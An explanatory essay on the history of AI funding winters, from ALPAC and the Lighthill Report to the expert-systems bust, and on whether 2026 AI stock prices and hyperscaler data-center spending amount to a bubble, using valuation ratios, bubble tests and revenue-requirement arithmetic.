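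ALPAC wanted the government to keep funding the science, and its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on using computers to study language. But Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the committee's report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, and that an interest in the subject became "almost shameful". The report may get too much of the blame, because the Air Force, the largest funder, had already cut its spending from $1.5 million in 1959 to $561,000 in 1962. Its spending rose sharply in 1964 but fell to $680,000 in 1965.

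### Congress and the Pentagon's research agency

The biggest funder of AI overall was the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). In the 1960s it gave generous grants to a few laboratories, mainly at MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or any promise of specific results. One large computing project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, according to the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*.

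Congress ended this arrangement for reasons that had little to do with AI. During the Vietnam War, many people worried that the military had too much power over university research. The Mansfield Amendment, which KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check* identifies as part of a 1969 law, required defense research to have a demonstrated military purpose. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, dates an explicit ban on ARPA funding non-military work to 1973. ARPA could still pay for AI, but researchers now had to justify each project by its military use.

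In 1971, ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to a speech recognition program, and planned to continue for another five. Its advisers set a goal of recognizing 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. One system from Carnegie Mellon University came close to the goal and may have exceeded it. But nobody had fully worked out in advance how to test the systems, so people disagreed about whether the program had succeeded. Some of the agency's managers thought it had failed, and the agency canceled the second five years. The National Academies account suggests that the unclear test mattered about as much as the technology.

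### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

In Britain, the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. Lighthill was an expert on fluid dynamics and had no background in AI. He billed the council for 39 days of work (Agar, 2020, *What is science for?*).

The *Lighthill Report* (1973) approved of research that automated particular tasks and research that used computers to model the brain and nervous system. Lighthill was much more doubtful about work meant to connect the two, such as building robots that stacked toy blocks. He argued that without that connection, AI was hardly a single field.

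He blamed many of the field's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion". AI programs often solved problems by searching through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences multiplies with each added step. With ten choices at each step, a program has to check 100,000 sequences to look five steps ahead and 10 billion to look ten steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further.

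Programs could skip most of the search by using rules of thumb, but people had to supply those rules from their own knowledge of the problem. A program that did well on one kind of problem was therefore little use on another. Lighthill's best example of success was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds and relied on a large store of detailed knowledge of chemistry.

This was a good argument against the methods of 1972 but a weaker one against AI in general, because a program that learned from examples wouldn't need people to write down everything it used. Lighthill considered this approach for speech recognition and thought it could work only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. By 1984 IBM had a system, trained on a huge collection of text, that could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of five thousand, although a mainframe took all night to process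 one sentence.

The review may also not have been independent. Agar found that the council had steered Lighthill beforehand. Haigh goes further and writes that the council wanted to justify cutting off funding to Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI center in Britain. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, replied on behalf of the criticized researchers in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*. He complained that Lighthill named many researchers but cited none of their papers.

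An overview published with the Lighthill report describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders, which lasted almost a decade. Research continued on a smaller scale until the government's Alvey program revived it in the 1980s. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh "to flourish" by sidelining Michie. But Agar also cites a review from the same year, which recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Roger Needham, who co-wrote the review, had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973.

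### How cold the 1970s were

Haigh thinks the usual account of the AI winter describes a few famous laboratories and not the field. In that account, which Technology's Stories follows, AI's pioneers made promises they couldn't keep, and ARPA cut their funding when it realized this. But the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, after what were supposedly the worst years of the winter. The society as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978.

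These figures are good evidence that interest in AI didn't collapse, but much weaker evidence about funding, because joining a professional group costs far less than running a laboratory. Haigh argues convincingly that the figures and the memoirs differ because the laboratories that had depended on ARPA suffered most, and their researchers were also the most likely to write memoirs and give speeches. The 1970s winter was probably a real funding crisis at a few elite laboratories, and in Britain, while the field as a whole grew.

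### Expert systems and the Lisp machine

The boom of the 1980s grew out of the kind of program Lighthill had praised. Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped create DENDRAL, promoted "expert systems", which used hundreds of if-then rules to do a specialist's work. To build one, an engineer interviewed an expert, wrote down rules and ran the program on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the expert what to change.

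The most famous success was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders into detailed plans for building each machine. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985.

Governments joined in, largely out of fear of Japan. In 1982 the Japanese government had launched its Fifth Generation project to build a new type of computer that could reason and process ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned that Japan would overtake America in computing unless America spent heavily on expert systems. DARPA began its Strategic Computing program in 1983 and spent about $1 billion over ten years, though much of that went to chips and computers. The program's planners assumed that existing AI methods would be ready for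 large-scale military use once computers got faster.

At a conference in 1984, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which, within five years, Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation project failed, every startup closed and nobody could get money for AI. He noted that some people were already calling this an "AI winter". Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes how much of it came true. But attendance at AI conferences did not peak until two years after he spoke, so anyone who took his warning to mean the boom was already over would have been early.

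Hardware makers were among the first to suffer. Most American AI researchers programmed in a language called Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics sold expensive workstations designed to run it quickly. These companies had sold perhaps 7,000 machines by 1988. Sun and Apollo made general-purpose workstations for a much larger market, so they had far more revenue to spend on improvements. Once their machines could run AI software well enough at a much lower price, few customers had a reason to buy a specialized one. Wikipedia dates the collapse of the Lisp machine market to 1987.

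A customer could switch to a cheaper workstation without losing faith in expert systems, but the software had deeper problems. Expert systems gave unreliable answers when a case fell outside their rules, and they couldn't learn, so people had to update them as the world changed. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical employees maintaining its expert systems. That was probably worthwhile for DEC, which the systems saved $40 million a year, but few companies had such a valuable task to automate. Senator adds that even a good system often saved little time, because the task it automated, such as a doctor's diagnosis, was only a small part of the job.

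Public funders withdrew around the same time. At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its self-driving land vehicle, the showpiece of its Strategic Computing program, and in 1988 it stopped new AI spending under the program. Speech recognition had gone well, but other projects had disappointed, and the Reagan administration was cutting budgets. DARPA shifted its focus to high-performance computing. Japan gave up the original goals of its Fifth Generation project in the 1990s.

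### What the cuts did to research

Figures as well as memoirs document this winter. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and didn't fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. Grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and new researchers. However, Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers. In South Korea, AI funding and publications kept rising.

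Some of the decline was only a change of name. Companies kept automating decisions with rules but called it "business logic", and Oracle built rule processing into its database software, so counting mentions of "expert systems" would exaggerate the decline in their use. Researchers could also work in neighboring fields. Federal funding for computer science as a whole grew from less than $10 million in 1960 to almost $1 billion in 1995, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

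Haigh argues that AI became more interesting once the dominant approach had lost its prestige. Judea Pearl rebuilt AI reasoning on probability, and Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yann LeCun at Bell Labs developed the neural networks behind today's AI. This doesn't show that the funding cuts helped, because much of this work had started before the bust and some of it depended on patient funders such as IBM and Bell Labs. With more money, neural networks might have succeeded sooner, although the researchers also needed faster computers and more data than anyone had in 1990.

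### Why disappointment is a weaker signal in 2026

Funders and customers abandoned earlier AI systems mainly because the systems didn't do what they had paid for. Cost mattered too, but it was usually high because the technology fell short, and people had to correct machine translations and maintain expert systems' rules. In 2026 the biggest doubts are whether AI companies can earn back what they spend and whether the public will accept what they are building.

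AI keeps getting more capable. Lighthill wrote that the combinatorial explosion had ruined hopes for theorem proving, among other things. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, had been open since 1991. A complaint that AI doesn't work is therefore weaker evidence of a turn than it would have been in 1973 or 1987.

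It is still some evidence, because a capable system can be too unreliable or too expensive for a particular business. Even companies whose products work well can lose their market. Symbolics, which made Lisp machines, lost its market because cheaper computers became good enough, and the same could happen to a company that spends billions on the best AI model if its customers are content with a cheaper one.

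It would also take many more people to end this boom. In the early 1970s, one council could set back AI research across Britain. Senator cites an estimate of more than $252 billion in corporate AI investment in 2024, about 250 times the figure for expert systems in 1985, without adjusting for inflation. No single official could stop investment on that scale by commissioning a critical report. But a few hyperscalers make many of the largest spending decisions, and their executives answer to shareholders.

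## What share prices can and cannot show

Share prices are an obvious place to look for the end of the AI boom, because anyone can check them daily and they fell before financing or construction did in the railway and telecom busts. But whether today's prices are too high depends on future earnings, which nobody can measure yet. Economists therefore compare prices with things they can measure, such as past profits, or look for suspicious patterns in the prices themselves.

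### What investors pay for earnings

The price-earnings ratio is the price of a share divided by the company's profit per share, usually over the past year. At one point in 2000, the network equipment maker Cisco traded at more than 200 times its earnings. *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* (Ren and Reinicke, 2026) puts the ratio for Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, below 50 in January 2026. A "forward" ratio instead uses the profit analysts expect over the next year. The Next Web's *The AI rally looks like the dot-com bubble. The companies do not* puts the forward ratio of the whole technology sector at about 30 in 2026, compared with 50 at the dot-com peak. AI shares are expensive on these figures, but much less so than internet shares were.

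One year's earnings can be unusually high or low, so the economist Robert Shiller devised the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, or CAPE, which divides the price by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. The CAPE of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, reached 44.19 in the dot-com boom. By June 2026 it was above 40 again, according to a note from the research firm Capital Economics summarized in *Stretched S&P 500 valuations may point to late-stage AI boom, strategist says* (Investing.com, 2026). The index covers much more than AI, but Euronews (2025) reported that AI-related shares had produced roughly 75 percent of its returns since the launch of ChatGPT.

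The CAPE makes the AI boom look much more like 2000 than the other ratios do, mainly because it uses average earnings over ten years, which lag behind when profits rise. Suppose a share costs $60, and the company earned $1 a share in each of five years and then $3 in each of the next five. The ordinary ratio is 20, but the CAPE is 30 because average earnings were $2. If profits stay at $3, the CAPE makes the share look too expensive. If they fall back to $1, the buyer has paid 60 times earnings, and both ratios made the share look too cheap.

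This lag also affects Capital Economics' estimate that the rise in the CAPE accounts for just over two-thirds of the S&P 500's gains since early 2023. Some of that two-thirds comes from profit growth that the ten-year average doesn't yet fully reflect, rather than from investors paying more for the same profits. The CAPE has been this high only once before in 155 years, and one case isn't enough to estimate the odds of a crash.

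### How a high price can be reasonable

Small changes in expected growth justify very different share prices. For investors who want a return of 8 percent a year, a share that will pay $1 next year is worth $25 if they expect its payments to grow by 4 percent a year forever after that. This is $1 divided by the difference between 8 and 4 percent. The share is worth about $17 if they expect growth of 2 percent, and $50 if they expect 6 percent.

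Now suppose investors think growth of 2 percent and growth of 6 percent are equally likely. They still expect 4 percent on average, but the share is worth about $33, the average of $17 and $50. Uncertainty alone has raised the price by a third. If investors later learn that growth will be 2 percent, the price will halve. On a chart this would look just like a bubble bursting, even though nobody had made a mistake.

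The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, the best-known defenders of this kind of explanation, argue that shares of innovative companies can rise and fall as they do in a bubble while investors learn what a new technology is worth. Wang and Chen (2026) draw on this work in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* and conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts of the market.

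This argument is a good reason not to infer a bubble from a high price, or even from a crash. But it can justify almost any price, because someone who wants to defend one can always assume a bit more uncertainty. If the possible growth rates are 1 and 7 percent, the average is still 4 percent, but the share is now worth $57. Wang and Chen describe the general difficulty, which the economist Eugene Fama calls a joint test. Anyone who tests whether a price is wrong is also testing their own model of the right price, so if the price looks wrong, the model may be wrong instead.

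### Looking for explosive prices

Another approach avoids estimating the right price and looks at how the price moves. Someone who knowingly overpays for a share does so in order to resell it. For this to be worthwhile, the overpriced part has to keep growing at least as fast as the money would grow elsewhere, so a bubble should compound. Economists call such growth "explosive". The most widely used test for it comes from Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*. It starts with a regression:

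change in price = a + b × (previous price) + c × (recent changes) + error

In a market without a bubble, prices roughly follow a random walk. Their current level doesn't help predict their next move, so b is zero. If b is above zero, the price tends to rise faster the higher it gets. With b at 0.02, a price of 100 rises by about 2 in the next period and a price of 200 by about 4. The test statistic is the estimate of b divided by its standard error, and a large positive number is evidence of explosive growth.

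A bubble and the crash after it can cancel out in a long series, so the test repeats the regression over every stretch of data above a minimum length and keeps the largest statistic. With 611 months of prices and a minimum of 50 months, there are about 158,000 stretches. The largest of so many statistics will be fairly high by chance. To allow for this, researchers simulate thousands of price histories without bubbles, note the largest statistic in each, and report a bubble only if the statistic from the real prices exceeds, say, 95 percent of the simulated ones. To date a bubble, they repeat the exercise for each month, using only the stretches that end in that month.

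Phillips and his colleagues applied the test to the S&P 500 from 1871 to 2010, using the ratio of prices to dividends so that price rises matched by dividends wouldn't count. It flagged the run-up to the 1929 crash, the boom of 1954, the months before October 1987 and the dot-com years. It also flagged the banking panic of 1907 and the crash of 1974, which were slumps, so a positive result doesn't always mean that prices were too high.

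Several groups have run this test or a competing one on AI shares. Most looked at the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla). *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom* (Basele, Phillips and Shi, 2025) found bubbles in the Nasdaq and all of the seven except Apple between December 2022 and January 2025. Their follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation* (2026), still found "clear signs of bubble exuberance" in most of the seven.

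Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, argue that the test is unreliable in the periods when people most want to use it. They simulated markets without speculation, in which a new technology made profits grow faster for a while and then more slowly. The test detected a bubble in 93 percent of the simulations when applied to prices, and in all of them when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends. Prices had grown explosively because investors correctly foresaw the profits.

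They therefore remove the part of the price that technology explains and test what is left. They measured how the Nasdaq had moved with computing investment, productivity and patents from 2006 to 2019, then used this relationship to predict prices from 2020 to 2025. Actual prices were on average about 17 percent lower than predicted, and they found no explosive growth in the gap. When they used the same method on the dot-com boom, they still found a bubble between December 1999 and March 2000, but only barely, and not in every version of the calculation.

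The AI result is weaker than it looks, because the method counts computing investment as a reason for prices to be high. If companies are spending far too much on data centers, the overspending raises the predicted price and hides the bubble. The method would have counted railway investment in 1847 as a technology fundamental too. Chen and his colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that a bubble found by their method is probably real, but that finding none doesn't prove there isn't one.

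Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, worry about a different source of false positives. AI shares swing more in some periods than in others, and a period of large swings can look like explosive growth. An older version of the Phillips test, which ignores these changes in volatility, found bubbles in 11 of the 12 large technology and chip companies they examined for 2022 to 2026. Their version, which allows for them, found bubbles in six. It dated the start of bubbles in Alphabet, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker Micron to autumn 2025, and these were still going when the data ended in 2026.

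| Study | Test | Nasdaq during the AI boom | Companies with explosive prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basele and colleagues | Phillips-Shi-Yu, on data from 2017 to January 2025 | Bubble | Six of the Magnificent Seven after December 2022 |
| Chen and colleagues | Phillips-Shi-Yu, on monthly data from 1975 to 2025 for the Nasdaq | No bubble | Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla |
| Chen and colleagues | The same test after removing the effect of technology | No bubble | Apple and Tesla |
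| Sarkar and Wells | Their own test, which allows for changing volatility | No bubble from 2020 to 2026 | Six of 12, including Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC and Micron |

Basele's group and Chen's group ran essentially the same test on the same index and got opposite answers. The choice of data apparently changed the result, so a single result for the Nasdaq deserves little weight. The evidence for bubbles in particular companies is somewhat better, especially for Nvidia and Alphabet, which show bubbles in three of the four rows. But in Chen's study, neither company shows a bubble once technology is accounted for.

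These tests cannot assess some of the most likely bubbles, because they need a long run of market prices and a private company's valuation changes only when it raises money. Wang and Chen are most suspicious of private companies that develop AI models, AI applications with thin profits, and speculative data center projects. The Next Web put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion, though the company had never made a profit.

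A test can correctly detect a bubble but date it too early to be useful. Sarkar and Wells date the start of the 1990s Nasdaq bubble to April 1995, almost five years before the peak. The index was then a little above 750, where it had started the year, and it never fell that low again, even at the bottom of the crash in 2002. The end dates can also mislead. By the same test, Nvidia's bubble collapsed in September 2024, but two months later the shares were at $147, about eight times their price in January 2023.

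### What usually follows a steep rise

One way to judge a boom is to find every similar rise in the past and count how many ended in a crash. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) does this for American industries from 1926 to 2014, in response to Fama's argument that there are no predictable bubbles because shares that have risen steeply don't do unusually badly afterward.

The study looked for industries of at least ten companies whose shares had gained 100 percent or more in two years and had beaten the rest of the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude shares that were only recovering from a slump, it also required a gain of 50 percent over five years. This rule, which ignores how a boom ended, produced 40 cases.

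Within two years, 21 of the 40 had crashed, meaning they had fallen at least 40 percent from a peak. An industry picked at random had a 14 percent chance of such a crash. Crashes were more likely after larger run-ups.

| Gain over two years, both in total and relative to the market | Share of cases that crashed within two years |
|---|---|
| At least 50 percent | 20 percent |
| At least 100 percent | 53 percent |
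| At least 150 percent | 80 percent |

Fama was still mostly right about average returns. Over the two years after the 40 run-ups, the average return was about zero, both in total and compared with the market. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42 percent on average, and the other 19 gained 46 percent. Health care shares, for example, doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose more than 65 percent a year for another three years. Even in the industries that crashed, prices rose another 30 percent on average before they peaked. An investor who bet against every run-up would have made roughly nothing, even though more than half the industries crashed.

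The 40 cases are also not all independent, because several belong to the same episode. Four of them, including software and computer hardware, come from the dot-com boom. Results from other countries are similar, though, with crashes following 53 of 107 run-ups.

AI shares as a whole don't seem to have met the 100 percent threshold. Ren and Reinicke report that the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq, gained 130 percent in the three years from the end of 2022 to early January 2026, while the S&P 500 gained 79 percent. Chip companies rose faster, and their industry might meet the threshold on its own. Judging by the record, the risk of a crash in a broad basket of AI shares seems higher than usual, but is probably well below one in two.

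Greenwood and his colleagues also compared the run-ups that crashed with those that didn't. Before a crash, volatility had usually increased, companies had issued more new shares, the rise had accelerated, and young companies' shares had risen faster than those of older ones. Sales growth didn't distinguish the two groups in the American data, although it had some predictive value abroad. This matters because people often cite AI companies' fast-growing sales as the reason this boom is safer than earlier ones.

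### A bubble in earnings

In March 2026, John Higgins of Capital Economics told Fortune that, judged by valuations, the AI bubble had arguably burst already. *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the price-earnings ratios of large technology companies had been falling since about October 2025 and were the lowest since the pandemic. Higgins was more worried about a bubble in earnings, which he thinks the usual ratios may miss. If profits are inflated, a share can look reasonably priced until those profits fall.

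This happens to the buyer of the $60 share when profits fall back to $1. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had just reached $68.1 billion, 73 percent more than a year earlier, and much of it came from companies building data centers. Those companies could cut their orders if demand for AI disappointed them or the wider economy weakened. Railway shares in 1845 also looked reasonable to anyone who considered only the next two years of dividends.

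Higgins's distinction seems right, and it explains why a low ratio is not very reassuring when profits depend on a boom in spending. High ratios suggest a bubble in valuations, but low ratios don't rule out a bubble in earnings. Judging whether there is a bubble therefore also requires separate evidence on whether the profits will last.

An index of technology shares can fall because investors have become more confident in AI. Part of the fall in valuations happened because investors sold shares in software companies, fearing that AI agents would replace those companies' products. Salesforce and ServiceNow each lost about 30 percent of their value in the first three months of 2026.

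### Warnings that came too early

The Nasdaq closed at about 1,300 on December 5, 1996, the day Greenspan warned of "irrational exuberance". It peaked at 5,049 in March 2000, 288 percent above that close, and fell to 1,114 in October 2002, 14 percent below it. Prices took more than five years to drop below their level on the day of the warning.

An investor could have acted on the warning by selling the index short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. A $1,000 bet would have been down about $2,900 at the peak. Someone who held on and closed the bet on the best day in 2002 would have made about $140, but most people would have run out of money or patience long before then. Michael Hartnett, a strategist at Bank of America, warned investors in the AI boom about the same problem, because the last stretch of a bubble is typically the steepest.

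Capital Economics has also postponed its forecast of when the AI bubble will burst. Arabian Business reported an early forecast by the firm that the S&P 500 would peak at 6,500 in 2025 and the bubble would burst in 2026. By February 2026, the firm expected it to burst in 2027 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The stock market bubble will burst in 2027*). On its podcast, *The Weekly Briefing*, in mid-2026, it still expected a sharp downturn in 2027. But the firm had always said that prices would rise first, and they did.

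One of its reasons for concern was that investors were moving out of the biggest technology companies. In early 2026, shares of small companies were beating those of large ones by about 10 percentage points. Small companies also began to pull ahead about 11 months before the dot-com crash. But Higgins himself wrote that the shift "barely registers" against the long rise of large companies since the financial crisis, and Lichtenberg points out that similar shifts have often happened without a crash. Using the shift to predict the year of a crash is therefore close to guesswork.

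Several falls in AI share prices have turned out to be false alarms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival the best American ones while using far less computing power. Investors worried that demand for chips would collapse, and Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day, but spending on AI infrastructure doubled that year. In November 2025, more than 12,000 news stories mentioned an "AI bubble", about as many as in the previous ten months combined. The S&P 500 fell by only about 5 percent and set a new record the next month.

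| Alarm | Size of the fall | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025: DeepSeek's model | Nvidia fell 17 percent in one day | New high in June 2025, about five months later |
| April 2025: new American tariffs | The Nasdaq fell 24 percent from its December peak | New high in June 2025, less than three months after the low |
| November 2025: fears of an AI bubble | The S&P 500 fell about 5 percent from its October peak | New high in December 2025, three weeks after the low |
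| Early 2026: falling technology valuations | The Nasdaq-100 fell more than 10 percent from its February high | Recovered by the summer |

The tariff alarm had little to do with AI, but it delayed Nvidia's recovery from the DeepSeek alarm and is the only one of the four in which an index fell by more than 20 percent. Someone who declared the boom over as soon as the index had fallen that far would have done so near the bottom, just before a long rise. By November 20, the sell-off that began in October 2026 had briefly taken the Nasdaq-100 more than 20 percent below its high, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). Prices had fallen about as far during the tariff alarm in April 2025.

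## Comparing AI spending with AI revenue

Whether the profits behind AI share prices can last depends on what customers will pay for AI. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers and chips, and they need to earn it back before the chips wear out or become obsolete. Comparisons of this spending with revenue can differ severalfold because people disagree about which revenue to count and how long a chip can generate it.

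### What the hyperscalers are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investment in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected their forecasts over the year.

| Company | Latest forecast for 2026 (October) | First forecast (January) | Increase, using the middle of each range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $200 billion | 10 percent |
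| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $175–185 billion | 11 percent |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | At least $140 billion (estimate) | At most 21 percent |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $115–135 billion | 12 percent |
| All four | $720–740 billion | At least $640 billion | At most 14 percent |

These figures showed no sign of a downturn. In the third quarter the four companies spent more than $210 billion, a record and 84 percent more than a year earlier. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. The four had spent about $515 billion by the end of September. Their plans leave $205 billion to $225 billion for the last quarter, so flat spending would be on plan. Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely.

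Not all of this money is for AI. Amazon's $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025, also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). But the totals leave out a lot that the companies have promised to spend later. At the end of September, Alphabet alone had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion of leases that hadn't started and other obligations.

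The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the latest four quarters from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion over those four quarters, but its free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026). The hyperscalers have so far funded their capital spending mostly from profits, and they can't increase it much further without borrowing more.

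### How much revenue would pay for it

An investment pays if its revenue covers the running costs, returns the original sum and rewards investors for waiting. The calculation works like a mortgage, in which equal yearly payments cover both interest and principal:

required yearly revenue = K × a / (1 − c)

a = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−L)

Here K is the sum invested, c is the share of revenue spent on running costs such as electricity and staff, r is the yearly return investors want, and L is the number of years the assets keep earning. The second line gives a, the yearly payment needed for each dollar invested.

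Suppose K is $700 billion, a little less than the four companies' forecast, and investors want 10 percent a year. If chips last five years, a is about 0.264, so the owners need $185 billion a year after running costs. If running costs take 40 percent of revenue, they need about $308 billion of revenue a year. If the chips last only three years, a rises to 0.402 and the revenue needed rises to about $469 billion a year.

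Running costs affect the required revenue about as much as the life of the chips does. With five-year chips, raising the share of revenue spent on running costs (c) from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the required revenue to $462 billion. Raising the return from 10 to 15 percent, with c still at 0.4, increases it only to $348 billion.

The right value of c depends on whose revenue we count. For a cloud company, which rents out computers over the internet, c mainly covers power, maintenance and staff. If we count what final customers pay OpenAI or Anthropic, c also has to cover those companies' researchers and salespeople, but not the rent they pay for computers, because that rent pays back K. In that case, 0.4 may well be too low.

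The $308 billion would pay for only one year's construction. Spending a further $1 trillion in 2027 would require another $440 billion a year in revenue, and the data centers from 2025 and earlier also have to earn back their cost. The formula assumes constant revenue, while AI revenue is growing fast. A growing business can make up an early shortfall later, but it doesn't have long if its chips last three to five years.

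### Which revenue counts

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Anthropic's was about $81 billion a month earlier, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Together they total $131 billion, or 43 percent of the $308 billion. Counting cloud revenue instead can give a much higher percentage.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the biggest cloud business, had sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter, 39 percent more than a year earlier. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103 percent to $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The table shows the quarterly figures multiplied by four.

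| What to count | Yearly rate | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue | $131 billion | Omits other companies' AI products and gains in older businesses such as advertising |
| The past year's increase in AWS and Google Cloud revenue | $114 billion | Includes ordinary computing, and money from AI companies that customers have already paid once |
| All AWS and Google Cloud revenue | $307 billion | Also includes everything these businesses sold before the boom |

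By the last measure, two cloud businesses alone already earn almost exactly the revenue that the 2026 spending requires. This measure is the least defensible of the three, because customers were paying for storage and ordinary computing long before ChatGPT, and that revenue also has to cover the cost of providing those services.

Adding the rows together would be worse, because it would count some of the same money twice. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100, and Anthropic pays $60 of that to Amazon for computing. Together, Anthropic and Amazon report $160 of revenue, but only $100 came from a customer outside the industry. If Amazon had also given Anthropic the $60 as an investment, Amazon could report $60 of sales even if the law firm had paid nothing. Amazon does own part of Anthropic, so this kind of vendor financing is a real possibility when suppliers' sales grow faster than their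 customers' sales.

Part of Google Cloud's growth also comes from other companies' AI investment. Google now sells complete computer systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, and *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that these systems were "a meaningful contributor" to the increase. A company that buys one for its data center records it as capital spending, which final customers still have to pay for.

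Some companies are making money from AI computing. AWS had an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the quarter, 39 percent of its sales, and Google Cloud's profit roughly tripled to $11.1 billion. But a company doesn't start deducting the cost of a data center from its profits until the data center is in use. The railway companies of 1847 also looked most profitable while many of their lines were still under construction.

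### Gains inside older products

Some of the return on AI is not reported as AI revenue. If better AI helps Meta choose advertisements, advertisers pay more and Meta reports the gain as advertising revenue. Meta (2026) reported that its third-quarter revenue rose 26 percent to $64.6 billion, while its costs rose 68 percent and its operating profit fell 37 percent. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) says advertising revenue also rose 26 percent.

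How much of the increase came from AI depends on how fast Meta would have grown without it, which nobody can observe. If revenue would have grown by 15 percent anyway, AI added about $5.7 billion in the quarter, or $23 billion a year. If it would have grown by 20 percent, AI added about $12 billion a year. With five-year chips and the other assumptions above, Meta's own 2026 spending requires about $62 billion a year in added revenue. Gains from earlier years also count toward that, so the gap doesn't prove that Meta is losing money on AI. But a 26 percent rise in sales is less impressive given how much the company is investing.

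It is also hard to tell how much of Google Search's 12 percent revenue growth came from AI. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was making people search more. But Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found that ad clicks rose by 8 percent and the price of each click by 4 percent. So about a third of the growth came from higher prices, which may have had nothing to do with AI.

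A company may also spend on AI to keep revenue it already has. If people would otherwise have left Google Search for a chatbot, the spending was worthwhile for Google even if its revenue never rose. This is a good reason for one company to invest, but it doesn't help the industry pay for its data centers, because rivals are spending to win the same customers.

### When prices drive the spending

Higher component prices increase K without adding computing power. If chips and other equipment cost 20 percent more than a year ago, $700 billion buys only what $583 billion would have bought then. Record spending can therefore partly reflect inflation, and companies still have to recover the extra cost from customers.

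Scarcity also lets the owners of existing computers charge more. Anthropic told investors that computing it buys under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). This is decent evidence against a glut in the third quarter, since buyers wouldn't pay extra if other computers were sitting idle. However, part of today's cloud revenue may disappear once the data centers now under construction open and the shortage eases.

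### How long chips last

Companies spread the cost of a long-lived asset over the years they expect to use it, and call each year's share depreciation. A server that costs $60,000 reduces profits by $10,000 a year if the company expects to use it for six years, and by $20,000 a year if it expects three. Either way, the company pays the full $60,000 in cash at the start.

Alphabet assumes its servers and network equipment will last six years. This equipment made up about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, or roughly $33 billion of the $51.4 billion it spent. Spreading that cost over six years reduces yearly profits by about $5.6 billion, while spreading it over three would reduce them by $11 billion. The difference comes from a single quarter's purchases, and it grows as the company buys more.

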